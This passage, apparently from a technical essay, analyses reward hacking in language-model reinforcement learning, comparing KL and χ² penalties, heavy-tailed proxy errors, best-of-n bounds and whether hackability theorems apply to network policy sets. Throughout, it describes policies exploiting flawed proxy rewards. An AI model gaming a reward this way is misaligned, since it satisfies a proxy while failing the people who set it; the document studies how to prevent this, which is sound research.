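The inequality is slightly loose because the part of w proportional to Z₂ contributes nothing to E_ref(w · D). Removing that part replaces χ² with χ² − (E_p(Z₂))². With three responses, the absolute value of E_ref(w · D) always equals the maximum this sharper bound allows, because every quantity with mean zero is then a combination of Z₁ and Z₂ (unless the two are perfectly correlated, in which case the penalty is zero). The bound is therefore exact whenever E_ref(w · D) is negative, as it is for every policy in the table. For "always the good answer",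 E_ref(w · D) is positive, so the true gain is 1.00 standard deviations, while the bound guarantees only about 0.95.

The sharper bound and the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues both guarantee an improvement in true reward exactly when the proxy gain, measured in standard deviations, exceeds √((1 − c²) · χ²). The simpler bound above requires a proxy gain 1/c times as large.

### When can a policy clear the hurdle?

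With one prompt, some policy always clears the hurdle if c > 0 and the model can choose any response distribution. Take

p(y) = π_ref(y) · (1 + δ · Z₂(y))

with δ small enough to keep every probability positive. The proxy gain is δ, and so is √χ², so the gain exceeds the hurdle for any positive c. The true gain is exactly c · δ.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this can fail. For every r between 0 and 1, they construct an environment in which some policy improves on the base policy under both rewards, but no policy meets the threshold. Their counterexamples are small bandits with several starting states, which here correspond to prompts. Much of the variation in reward is between prompts, and the policy can't affect which prompt it receives.

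Pooling prompts can also give a bad proxy a high correlation with the true return. Suppose two equally likely prompts each have two equally likely responses. The true returns are 11 and 9 on one prompt and 1 and −1 on the other. The proxy swaps the two returns within each prompt. The correlation over all four prompt-response pairs is 0.92, but the proxy ranks the two responses in the wrong order on both prompts.

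Subtracting the reference policy's average return on each prompt before computing the correlation avoids this. By the earlier result on prompt offsets, the subtraction doesn't change how either reward ranks policies. In this example, the correlation becomes −1. The derivation still works with several prompts, and some policy again clears the hurdle whenever the corrected correlation is positive.

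### KL adds up over tokens, but χ² multiplies

As noted earlier, the KL divergence between response distributions is the expected sum of the token-level log ratios. Grouping these by prefix gives

KL(p ‖ π_ref) = Σ_s P(s) · KL(π(· | s) ‖ π_ref(· | s))

where P(s) is the probability that the new policy reaches the prefix s. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a matching result for normalised occupancy measures in any deterministic environment where only one sequence of actions leads to each state. With discounting, each token's term has weight γ^d(s), and the total approaches the response-level KL as γ approaches 1. Their setting has no final step, so a finished text has to continue with forced, meaningless tokens.

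The χ² divergence contains the square of p(y)/π_ref(y), which is a product over tokens. One can compute it by working back from the leaves. Set W = 1 at each complete response and

W(s) = Σ_a W(sa) · π(a | s)² / π_ref(a | s)

at each prefix. Then χ² = W(root) − 1. If every token has the same divergence x regardless of the prefix, a response of T tokens has χ² = (1 + x)^T − 1.

Suppose the reference policy on the four-response tree chooses each token with probability 0.5, and the new policy chooses token a with probability 0.8 at every prefix. The table compares three ways to measure the change.

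| Divergence | Sum over tokens | Between occupancy measures | Between response distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| χ² | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The occupancy column uses γ = 1, counts only the two real token choices and scales the visits to sum to 1, so it averages the divergence after one token with the divergence after two. Its KL is lower than the response-level KL because this count includes no forced continuation.

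The gap between KL and χ² divergence becomes very large in long responses. Suppose a model makes 1,000 two-way choices and shifts each from 50–50 to 55–45. The KL divergence is about 5 nats, and the token-level χ² divergences sum to 10. The response-level χ² divergence is 1.01^1000 − 1, or about 21,000. To keep the penalty in the bound below one standard deviation, the correlation would have to exceed 0.99997. For long responses, the guarantee can be useless even when each token's distribution has hardly changed.

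### The correlation depends on which tokens carry the reward

Applying the original theorem directly to tokens reduces the χ² divergence, but two rewards that give every policy the same value can then have zero correlation. Suppose the reference policy again chooses each token with probability 0.5. One reward gives 1 if the first token is a, −1 if it is b, and nothing for the second token. Another gives nothing for the first token, then 1 for either second token after a and −1 for either second token after b. Both have the return vector (1, 1, −1, −1), so they give every policy the same value. But on every edge at least one of the rewards is zero, and both average zero, so their token-level correlation is zero and the second doesn't count as a correlated proxy for the first.

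If the rewards give 0 in place of −1, the returns are still identical, but the token-level correlation falls to −1/3. The correlation can also be misleadingly high. Suppose two rewards are paid entirely on the second token and have opposite returns, (1, 1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1, 1). We can shape both by adding 10 to the first token's reward if that token is a and subtracting 10 if it is b, then subtracting 10 from the second token's reward after a and adding 10 after b. The returns are still opposite, but the token-level correlation is 0.995.

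The theorem still holds in these cases. Shaping inflates the standard deviations, so the gains in the inequality become small compared with the penalty. But the correlation no longer indicates whether the rewards rank policies similarly. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this problem in their language-model experiments by treating the complete response as one action, which makes the correlation depend only on returns.

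### Experiments with different penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five environments: merging traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, a language model and a tomato-watering robot. Without a penalty, reward hacking occurred in all five. In the traffic simulator, where the proxy was average speed, cars learned to block the on-ramp so that traffic on the motorway moved faster.

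The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands. "Action" penalties compare action probabilities in each state, while "occupancy" penalties compare state-action occupancy measures.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
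| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as action | 6.86 |
| Occupancy χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as action | 9.17 |

Occupancy penalties helped most where small changes in behaviour add up over time, as in insulin dosing. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on action distributions can't guarantee an improvement in general. In their counterexample, an agent waits in one state and has a small chance of leaving at each step. Doubling that chance causes little average divergence per step but greatly changes where the agent spends its time. The usual KL penalty for text avoids this problem because it sums over tokens. A penalty averaged over tokens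 would have the same weakness, since the model with 1,000 choices has an average KL of only 0.005 nats per token.

For the language model, the two action penalties are equivalent to the occupancy penalties because each response is one action. The experiment trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. The χ² penalty did slightly better than KL and varied less between runs. Its median true reward exceeded the base policy's over a 100-fold range of penalty strengths, compared with about a 3-fold range for KL. GPT-4o mini also compared the responses with the base policy's. Win rates were 52% to 54% across the five χ² runs and 12% to 54% across the KL runs, one of which was a clear case of reward hacking.

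This comparison may understate how well an ordinary KL penalty works. The paper adds the following term for each sampled response to the training loss, multiplied by the penalty strength:

log(π/π_ref) + π_ref/π − 1

Averaged over the model's responses, this loss equals the KL divergence from the reference policy. But software usually differentiates an added loss while holding the sampled responses fixed. The logarithm's gradient then averages to zero, which leaves the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction. That divergence increases little when a rare response becomes common. In the exploit example, moving half of all probability to the exploit gives a divergence of 0.69 nats in this direction and 2.76 in the usual one. The χ² loss contains the same π_ref/π term plus a term that does penalise such moves. If the code works this way, the experiment shows the benefit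 of adding that penalty, but not that χ² works better than the standard KL penalty.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A guarantee based on KL needs stronger assumptions about the proxy's error. Let e(y) be the error on response y. For any t > 0,

E_p(e) ≤ ( KL(p ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref(exp(t · e)) ) / t

This follows because exponential tilting maximises t · E_p(e) − KL, and the maximum is the logarithm of the normalising constant. Unlike the χ² bound, which depends on the variance of the error, this bound depends on the average of the error's exponential, which rare large errors can make very large or infinite.

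*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy return is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy value and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. If the true return is light-tailed, its average can't rise appreciably when the KL divergence is tiny, so nearly all the gain in proxy value is error.

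The construction raises the probability of a proxy return above a high threshold t to k/t. This adds at least about k to the average return, while the KL divergence from the reference policy goes to zero as t grows. For example, suppose that the probability of a return above x is 1/x³. Raising the probability of a return above one million from 10^−18 to 1 in 10,000 increases the average return by about 150, with a KL divergence of about 0.003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the probability is e^(−x), increasing the average by k instead requires a divergence of about k nats, however high the threshold is.

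The theorem covers decision processes with deterministic transitions and terminal states, in which the return depends only on the final state. A prefix tree meets the last condition for any token rewards, because a complete response records the whole path. The theorem also covers environments where paths merge, as long as the path taken doesn't affect the return. The last step of the proof constructs a policy with the desired distribution. For a tree, this step is the ratio formula from the section on occupancies.

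On a finite tree, the conclusion can't hold literally. As Kwa and colleagues note, a finite set of responses has a highest return, so the distribution of returns can't be heavy-tailed in the technical sense. Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average return to the range of returns times √(KL/2), so the gain must vanish as KL goes to zero. But the limit can still be large at a small KL if the range is huge. With a range of one million, it is nearly 40,000 at 0.003 nats.

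On a finite tree, the importance of an error depends on its size relative to the rarity of the response. Suppose a response scores L more than the average, and the model raises its probability from f to q, where q is small but much larger than f. The proxy value rises by about qL, and the KL divergence is about q · log(q/f). With a penalty of strength β, this change raises the penalized objective only if L is greater than about β · log(q/f).

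Kwa and colleagues looked for such responses with an adversarial text search. The highest-scoring text they found scored 2.24 on a reward model with 7 billion parameters, compared with a base average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the language model was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would diverge from the language model by 13.35 nats and raise the average score by about 0.019. (The paper reports 0.026, which doesn't match its other figures.) The scores of 16,000 ordinary samples also looked approximately normal. This evidence suggests light tails, although the search couldn't cover the whole space and the tests measured the scores, not their errors.

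Light tails alone don't make a proxy safe. Kwa and colleagues' positive result for light-tailed errors also assumes that the error is independent of the true return. Under these conditions, if the true return has no upper limit, reducing the KL penalty can raise its average without limit. The covariance rule gives a simple version for finite trees. If the error is independent of the true return under the reference policy, it stays independent along the tilting path, because the exponential of a sum is a product. The covariance between true and proxy returns therefore equals the variance of the true return, so the true value never falls.

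Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think it fails in practice, which may explain the falls that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues show in a footnote that it isn't enough for the error to average zero at every true return. In their example, the true return is normal with standard deviation 1, and the error is random only when the true return is between −1 and 1. Selecting for very high proxy returns then mostly selects large errors. They say the average true return goes to 0, but it should go to 1, because a higher true return within that interval still helps a response reach a very high proxy return. In either case, the average stops rising.

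### Small average error, large loss

Reward models usually have a low average error on their training distribution, and a low error implies a high correlation. Let ε² be the proxy's mean squared error under the reference policy. Since 1 − c² is the smallest mean squared error of any linear prediction of Z₁ from the proxy,

1 − c² ≤ ε²/σ₁²

This is slightly stronger than the corresponding lemma of Laidlaw and colleagues, which gives c ≥ 1 − ε²/σ₁². In the exploit example, ε² is 0.009, so the right-hand side of the stronger inequality is 0.0357, and the exact value is 0.0354. The penalty in the response-level bound is therefore at most √(ε² · χ²)/σ₁.

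The same product appears in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), which studies how to choose responses with an imperfect reward model. A policy p's coverage is the average of p(y)/π_ref(y) over its own responses, which equals 1 + χ². The paper proves that for any selection method, there are true and proxy rewards with mean squared error ε² for which the method's expected true reward is at least ¼ · √(C · ε²) below that of some policy with coverage at most C. If ε is 0.01 and C is 10,000, the shortfall is at least 0.25.

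The exploit example shows that low error alone can't prevent a large loss. If the exploit's initial probability is f, the mean squared error is 9f, which can be arbitrarily small. But maximising the proxy still leads to the exploit, whose true return is 2 below the best. A KL penalty helps only if the error is small enough for the penalty's strength. On the tilting path, the exploit becomes as common as the good answer when f is about 0.5 · e^(−λ). Keeping the exploit less common than the good answer therefore requires a mean squared error below about 4.5 · e^(−λ), which is less than 10^−8 when λ = 20.

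Best-of-n sampling has a milder version of this problem. The selected response's percentile u has density n · u^(n−1), which gives a χ² divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). This is about n/2 when n is large, while the KL divergence grows only as log n. Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall by the sum of two terms. One falls as 1/n, because more samples are more likely to include a good response, and the other is proportional to ε√n and accounts for the proxy's errors. With the best n, the bound is proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, and for some problems best-of-n can do no better. Their lower bound for all methods is proportional to ε, which is smaller than ε^(2/3) when ε is small.

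To reach the lower limit, they use the policy that maximises the proxy value minus β/2 times the χ² divergence:

p(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (G₂(y) − m)/β)

where m makes the probabilities sum to 1. A response's relative probability rises linearly with its score, whereas under tilting it rises exponentially. In the exploit example, the true value on this path peaks at 0.992, compared with 0.98 for best-of-n and 0.88 for tilting. The peak comes at β = 0.501, when the useless answers have just disappeared and the exploit's probability is 0.4%. Reducing β to 0.001 still leads to always writing the exploit.

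The method, InferenceTimePessimism, estimates m from samples and then accepts or rejects new samples to match this distribution. For a fixed β, its guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of samples grows. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) apply the same kind of penalty during training by changing one line of DPO. They argue that KL regularisation is too weak to prevent overfitting to the reward data.

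### What training can measure

The assumptions behind these guarantees concern quantities that are hard to estimate from ordinary training data.

| Guarantee | What it assumes | What training can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Correlation under the reference policy | An estimate from reference responses with true-reward labels |
| Kwa and colleagues | Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true return | The distribution of proxy scores, but not the far tail |
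| Huang and colleagues | Mean squared error, and the coverage of a good policy | An estimate of the error, but not the coverage of an unknown policy |

A sample from the reference policy can miss the responses where the proxy and true reward differ. In the exploit example, 500 reference responses contain no exploit about 61% of the time. The proxy then matches the true reward on every sampled response, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the estimated penalty is zero. If the exploit's proxy return were 1,000 instead of 2, the actual correlation would be −0.08, but a sample without the exploit would give the same estimates.

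Estimating the χ² divergence of a trained model is also difficult, even though developers can compute both policies' probabilities for any sampled response. In the example with 1,000 two-way choices, a typical response is about 150 times as likely under the trained model as under the reference policy, but the average ratio is about 21,000. Most of that average comes from responses that appear about once in a thousand samples, so a few hundred samples will usually give an estimate that is much too low. The KL divergence is easier to estimate because it averages the logarithm of the ratio.

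In the guarantee of Huang and colleagues, the coverage C is measured for a good policy that nobody has found yet. Their theory sets β in proportion to √(ε²/C), so a designer who doesn't know C has to tune β, as they acknowledge. In the exploit example, with "always the good answer" as the comparison policy and a proportionality constant of 1, the formula gives β = 0.067, which yields a true value of 0.97.

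Labels on the trained model's own responses are more informative about exploits that training has already made common. If the exploit's probability has risen to 10%, a sample of 50 responses has a 99.5% chance of including it at least once. Those labels also estimate the true value directly, without assumptions about correlation or tails.

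## Do the theorems apply to the policies a language model can represent?

The impossibility theorem doesn't apply directly to a language model, because the response distributions that a network of fixed size can produce contain no open set. But for many networks, a different argument gives a weaker form of its conclusion. If the proxy and the true reward both vary over the network's policies, they are either hackable or equivalent on those policies, but equivalent rewards need not be equal up to scale and a constant.

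### Counting parameters against responses

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 steps, there are 100,000^1000 = 10^5000 full-length responses, and the simplex of response distributions has about as many dimensions. A network with a trillion parameters has 10^12 adjustable numbers. Its response probabilities vary smoothly with those numbers, and a smooth function can't raise the dimension of a set. The network's distributions therefore have zero volume in the simplex and can't contain an open set, which would have positive volume. This is already true for responses of three tokens, since there are 10^15 of them and only 10^12 parameters.

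So the theorem's premise doesn't hold, but that alone doesn't make any proxy safe. Skalse and colleagues give no general test for such sets, and their two examples have opposite outcomes. In both, the proxy gives B and C the same return. For example, the true returns of A, B and C could be 1, 0.4 and 0, and their proxy returns 1, 0.4 and 0.4.

On the set described earlier ("always A" plus every mixture of B and C), the proxy is a simplification. Judging by the caption of the paper's figure, the other set contains the mixtures of A with B and of A with C. In that set, the policy that writes A 20% of the time and C otherwise has a true value of 0.2 and a proxy value of 0.52. "Always B" scores 0.4 on both, so the two policies form an inversion. Both sets are thin, since each consists of lines and points in a triangle, so the outcome depends on where the set lies as well as on its thinness.

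### Restricted models on the four-response tree

The return vectors (3, 2, 1, 0) and (3, 3, 1, 0) from the first example of a tree show what happens as a model loses parameters. Suppose the model writes a as its first token with probability q₁ and a as its second with probability q₂, whatever the first token was. Its true and proxy values are

J₁ = 2q₁ + q₂

J₂ = 3q₁ + q₂ − q₁q₂

These policies form a curved surface inside a three-dimensional simplex. An even simpler model uses the same probability q for both tokens, which gives J₁ = 3q and J₂ = 4q − q². Both increase with q, so this model has no inversion.

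| Policies | Free parameters | Largest inversion |
|---|---|---|
| any response distribution | 3 | 0.5 |
| second token ignores the first | 2 | 0.5 |
| same probability for both tokens | 1 | none |

The last column gives the largest value that the smaller of the two differences can reach. Dropping from three parameters to two doesn't reduce it. "Always ab" has a true value of 2 and a proxy value of 3, while a model with q₁ = 0.75 and q₂ = 1 has a true value and a proxy value of 2.5.

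### When the gradients disagree

A version of the theorem for networks can start from gradients. Let θ be the list of parameters, and let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the true and proxy values with respect to θ. Suppose that at some setting neither gradient is zero and the angle φ between them isn't zero either. Take a step in the direction

v = g₁/‖g₁‖ − g₂/‖g₂‖

The two values then change at the rates

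g₁ · v = ‖g₁‖ (1 − cos φ)

g₂ · v = −‖g₂‖ (1 − cos φ)

The first rate is positive and the second is negative. If the step is short enough, the curvature of J₁ and J₂ can't change either sign, so the policies before and after the step form an inversion.

In the two-parameter example, the gradients of the true and proxy values at q₁ = q₂ = 0.5 are (2, 1) and (2.5, 0.5), only 15° apart. Moving roughly in the direction v, to q₁ = 0.4 and q₂ = 0.8, raises the true value from 1.5 to 1.6 and lowers the proxy value from 1.75 to 1.68.

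The local lemma of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends from policies to parameters. The lemma assumes an open set of policies, but its proof requires only that both values are differentiable and that a short step in any direction stays within the set. Parameters meet both conditions even when the resulting policies are extremely sparse in the simplex.

Such a conflict is also hard to avoid by chance. The gradient of a value is Σ_y G(y) ∇p_θ(y), which is linear in the return vector G. Let r be the number of independent directions in which small parameter changes move the response distribution. With N responses, the proxies whose gradient is zero or points the same way as a given non-zero g₁ form a set of dimension N − r + 1. For unrestricted policies r is N − 1, which leaves two dimensions, the scale and the constant. For a network, r is at most the number of parameters, so far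 more proxies avoid a conflict at that parameter setting. These proxies still have measure zero among all proxies when r is at least 2, so adding independent noise from a continuous distribution to every response's score would make the gradients conflict with probability 1.

A reward model is a network with a limited number of parameters, so the proxies it can represent form a thin set of their own. This count applies to random lists of scores and doesn't show how many of those learned proxies avoid conflicts.

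### Hackable or equivalent

Gradients could also agree in direction at every setting. For unrestricted policies, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that this implies the two rewards are equivalent. The proof relies on two consequences of the geometry of occupancy measures: a non-trivial reward has no zero gradients in the interior of policy space, and the policies with any given value form a connected set. Neither is guaranteed in parameter space. In a one-parameter family, for example, the gradients could always agree in direction while both values peak at the same two settings, with the true value higher at the left peak and the proxy value higher at the right. The two peaks would then form an inversion. It has not been proved whether agreement everywhere implies equivalence for transformers, the usual architecture of language models.

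Hackability itself doesn't depend on that question if both values are analytic, meaning that near every parameter setting they equal a convergent power series. This holds for a network built from softmax and smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU. Under this condition, if the parameter space is connected and two non-trivial rewards have no inversion on the network's policies, the rewards are equivalent on those policies. The paper doesn't state this result, but the proof is short.

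1. Let θ and θ′ be settings with the same true value c, and suppose other settings have true values above and below c. An analytic function that isn't constant has no plateaus, so every setting with value c has different values arbitrarily close to it.
2. Some setting η with value c must have both higher and lower true values arbitrarily close to it. Otherwise, the settings above c and those below c, each with its boundary, would divide the parameter space into two separate closed parts, which is impossible for a connected space.
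3. If η had a higher proxy value than θ, some setting near η would have a true value below c and still have a higher proxy value than θ. That would be an inversion. If η had a lower proxy value than θ, a nearby setting with a true value above c would give one. So η and θ tie under the proxy, and so do η and θ′.
4. Therefore θ and θ′ tie under the proxy. Exchanging the two rewards shows that proxy ties are also true ties. Without inversions, the two orders must then be the same.

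If c is the highest or lowest true value that the network attains, and the proxy assigns different values to θ and θ′, then an inversion follows directly from the lack of plateaus.

The result doesn't cover networks that switch abruptly, such as those that send each token to a few of many "expert" subnetworks. It also doesn't establish what equivalence requires. In the one-parameter example, the proxy is equivalent to the true reward even though its return vector isn't a scaled and shifted copy of the true one. In the two-parameter example, every equivalent proxy must be such a copy. With one probability fixed, the true and proxy values are both linear in the other probability, so any function that converts one value into the other must also be linear. The values on the surface determine all four returns, so the same relation holds between the return vectors. For a transformer, the range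 of equivalent proxies lies somewhere between these cases, and we can't tell where from parameter counts alone.

### Finite precision

A stored network is a finite list of bits. A trillion parameters of 16 bits each allow at most 2^(1.6 × 10^13) settings, so the set of policies is finite and the existence theorem applies. But the theorem is little help here, because safe proxies on a finely spaced set must nearly match the true reward's spacing, as the earlier mixtures of A and C showed.

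Rounding removes the smallest weight updates. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, can't register a change to a weight w smaller than about |w|/256. A single reinforcement learning update often falls below this threshold because the learning rates are so small. Many training programs also keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small changes can accumulate until they are large enough to change the 16-bit version.

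The inversion argument also holds under some rounding. If v raises one value and lowers the other, so does every direction close enough to v. So a rounded step still works if it is much longer than the gaps between representable numbers but short enough for the gradients to predict its effect. Some conflicts may be too weak for any step to meet both conditions.

### Greedy and truncated decoding

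Under greedy decoding, a sufficiently small parameter change leaves the response unchanged, except at a few parameter settings where the response jumps to a different one. The gradients of both values are therefore zero wherever they exist, so the local argument doesn't apply. Corollary 2 of Skalse and colleagues doesn't apply either, because it covers nearly deterministic policies with δ < 1, and greedy decoding corresponds to δ = 1. For a single prompt, all that matters is whether the two rewards rank any pair of fixed responses in opposite orders.

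The earlier approximation of random policies by deterministic ones, for many prompts, assumed that the model can choose its answer to each prompt separately. Choosing freely between two answers for each of n prompts takes n bits of storage, so a network with 16 trillion bits can't do this for more than 16 trillion prompts. A workload of 1,000 prompts is far below this limit, but being below the limit doesn't prove that a particular architecture can make all the choices.

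Truncated sampling keeps only the most likely tokens at each prefix and rescales their probabilities. Top-k sampling keeps k tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group whose total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9. When truncation discards tokens, their probability becomes zero, so the resulting policies contain no open set even if the underlying model can represent every policy.

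For such an unrestricted model, the theorem's conclusion still holds under top-k sampling with k ≥ 2. On a tree, a hackable pair always has an inversion between two responses or between one response and a mixture of two others. Two responses diverge at exactly one prefix, so keeping two tokens there is enough to mix them. At every other prefix along the way, the model can give one token nearly all the probability. For a real network, the gradient argument also applies wherever small parameter changes leave the set of retained tokens unchanged.

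Truncation can still keep an exploit out of training. If the exploit begins with an improbable token, truncated sampling may never produce it, and then there is no sample to reinforce.

### Low-rank outputs

The last layer of a language model multiplies an internal vector of d numbers by a matrix to get a logit for each token. If d is 5,000 and the vocabulary is 100,000, the logits at every prefix lie in a 5,000-dimensional subspace of the 100,000-dimensional logit space, a restriction called the softmax bottleneck. As a result, the next-token distributions that the model can produce with a fixed output matrix contain no open set, even at a single prefix.

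A bottleneck must be very narrow to prevent hacking. To see this for single-token responses, let p(y) be proportional to exp(h · u(y)), where h is the internal vector and u(y) is the matrix row for y. The gradient of a value with respect to h is the covariance of the return with u. In the earlier example, the proxy gives B a return of 0.9 instead of 0.4. If h is a single number and u equals the true return, changing h moves the model along a tilting path, where the proxy and true return have no inversion. If h has two numbers and the matrix rows don't lie on one line, the model can produce every distribution that gives all three responses some probability. The inversion between B and an even mixture of A and C then reappears, because the model can approximate both arbitrarily closely.

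The bottleneck applies to one token at a time. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked for similar low-rank structure across longer texts in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. They built a matrix with a row for each opening text and a column for each pair of a continuation and a next token. Each entry is the logit of that token after the opening and the continuation, minus the average logit at that position. They measured how well low-rank matrices approximate this matrix, using up to 10,000 openings and 10,000 continuations and models of up to 7 billion parameters. They included only the 50 most likely next tokens for each continuation to keep the matrix manageable.

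The singular values, which measure how much each successive direction contributes, fell roughly as i^(−α). When α is above 0.5, the rank needed for a given accuracy stays bounded as the matrix grows, but when α is below 0.5, that rank grows in proportion to the matrix. The exponent α was about 0.536 for the model OLMo-7b and about 0.374 for an untrained network, so training creates the low-rank structure.

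A fixed rank can still be very large when α is so close to the threshold. If the power law continued indefinitely, the squared error left after r directions would shrink as r^(−0.072), and halving it would take about 15,000 times as many directions. The error in next-token probabilities could fall faster, because the squared error only gives an upper bound on the average KL divergence.

Golowich and colleagues also prove that a model over texts of T tokens has logit rank at most d exactly when a certain recurrent model with d internal numbers can reproduce it. The recurrent model has one d × d matrix for every token and time step and an output matrix for every step, so with vocabulary size |A| it has about T · |A| · (d² + d) parameters. For 1,000 steps and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, rank 100 gives about 10^12 parameters and rank 1,000 gives about 10^14. These are upper limits, but by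 this count low logit rank restricts a model no more than having a trillion parameters does.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) used a related method to learn a rank-4,000 imitation of a small story-writing model. The imitation's stories are readable but odd. In one, a baby bear "soundly looked down the newspaper". Even this imitation has far more than the two independent directions that a gradient conflict needs.

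### Training only a few parameters

Developers often restrict training further. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains only a correction AB, the product of two thin matrices. This usually leaves millions of trainable parameters in a model with billions. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) introduces TinyLoRA, which can shrink the correction to a single trained parameter, and reports successful reinforcement learning with 13 parameters. However, *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) notes that this result used models already trained to follow instructions. It finds that reinforcement learning on base models fails entirely when the trainable parameters are placed at random.

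Thirteen parameters are enough for the gradients of two rewards to point in different directions. With one trained parameter, the gradients can only point the same way, point opposite ways or be zero. Training one parameter can therefore avoid conflicts for a wide range of proxies, as in the example with equal token probabilities, but with two or more parameters the gradients point the same way only in special circumstances.

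Even when training can change every weight, its effect may be close to low-rank. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a rank-32 adapter, with 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the base model, learned to imitate a model trained by reinforcement learning. After training on 100 problems, the adapter matched that model's accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks for all four pairs of models tested. Equal accuracy doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the adapter captures the entire change in distribution, because response distributions with the same accuracy can differ in other ways that a true reward might value.

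Studies seem to disagree about whether the weight changes are low-rank. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that updates often left more than 70% of the weights unchanged but were nearly full-rank. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) describes updates as "low-rank yet effective". Both can be right if a few directions produce most of the gain in accuracy and many small ones make up the rest of the update. Rounding partly explains the unchanged weights. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that training consistently concentrates its changes in certain weights and that bfloat16 storage hides the tiny changes elsewhere.

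### How far reinforcement learning moves a model

A policy set can also be small because training stays near its starting point. If every policy that training reaches is within total variation distance δ of the reference policy, and true returns lie between 0 and 1, then the true values of any two of these policies differ by at most 2δ, so an inversion between them can lower true value by at most 2δ.

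Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. Reinforcement learning used a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, the model trained with reinforcement learning ended closer to the original model and kept more of its other abilities. They argue that this happens because reinforcement learning samples from the model's own distribution, so it mainly reweights responses that already have an appreciable probability.

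This doesn't show that the policies stay within a safe distance. Shenfeld and colleagues predict forgetting with KL(π_ref ‖ π), which increases little when a rare response becomes common, as the exploit example showed.

Token-level measurements leave a similar gap. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared next-token distributions before and after reinforcement learning and found almost no change at most positions (often more than 80%, sometimes more than 98%), even without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning changed the distributions at many more positions. But a single change near the root of a prefix tree can redirect all the probability below it. Suppose a model switches its first token from the opening of a good answer to the opening of an exploit, but continues from either opening as it would have before. In a 1,000-token response, 99.9% of the next-token distributions are unchanged, yet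 the model now writes the exploit.

### Does a smaller policy set make a proxy safer?

Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice requires limiting the set of policies or controlling optimisation. A network's architecture limits the set automatically, which is one reason to give the theorem less weight. Removing policies can remove inversions but can't add any, and an error in the proxy does no harm if the model can't change its responses to exploit it. In the one-parameter example, the proxy overrates ab by one point, but the model can't make ab more likely without also changing the probabilities of the other responses, and the true value still rises whenever the proxy value does.

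However, nobody designed the architecture to exclude harmful policies. The two-parameter model still has an inversion as large as any in the full simplex, and the result for analytic networks implies that every pair of reward functions is either hackable or equivalent. For these networks, the warning therefore still holds as a claim about the strict definition, even though its premise fails.

This result is less informative about training. The inversion from the gradient argument can be as small as the step that produces it, and training on the proxy follows g₂ instead of v. A small step along g₂ lowers the true value only if the angle between the gradients exceeds 90°. At the 15° angle in the example, such a step raises both values. The practical risk depends on how this angle changes during training and on which directions the restriction allows.

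*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) varied those directions in an experiment. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached a proxy reward of about 0.9 within about 50 steps and entered what the paper calls the hacking regime. By the second pass through the data, the true reward had fallen to zero. The paper's method restricts updates to a few trusted directions, chosen to match a clean training trajectory. With one direction, hacking didn't appear within 400 steps. With five or ten, the model entered the hacking regime at about step 200, but it kept more freedom to adapt.

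The number of directions can't be the whole explanation, since the method also selects directions that there is reason to trust. A trillion-parameter limit involves no such selection. In the same experiment, penalising large gradients gave only a limited delay. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes that penalty to steer training towards regions where the proxy is accurate, because a KL penalty also restricts how much the model can learn.

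A guarantee can also cover a much smaller set of policies than the network can represent. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves a result for two policies, the reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the repaired proxy. If there is no inversion between them and the optimised policy scores higher on the proxy, its true value is at least as high as the reference policy's. The result doesn't cover the intermediate policies that training passes through, including the one it reaches if it stops early.

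## What if the model does not write the whole text, or cannot see all of it?

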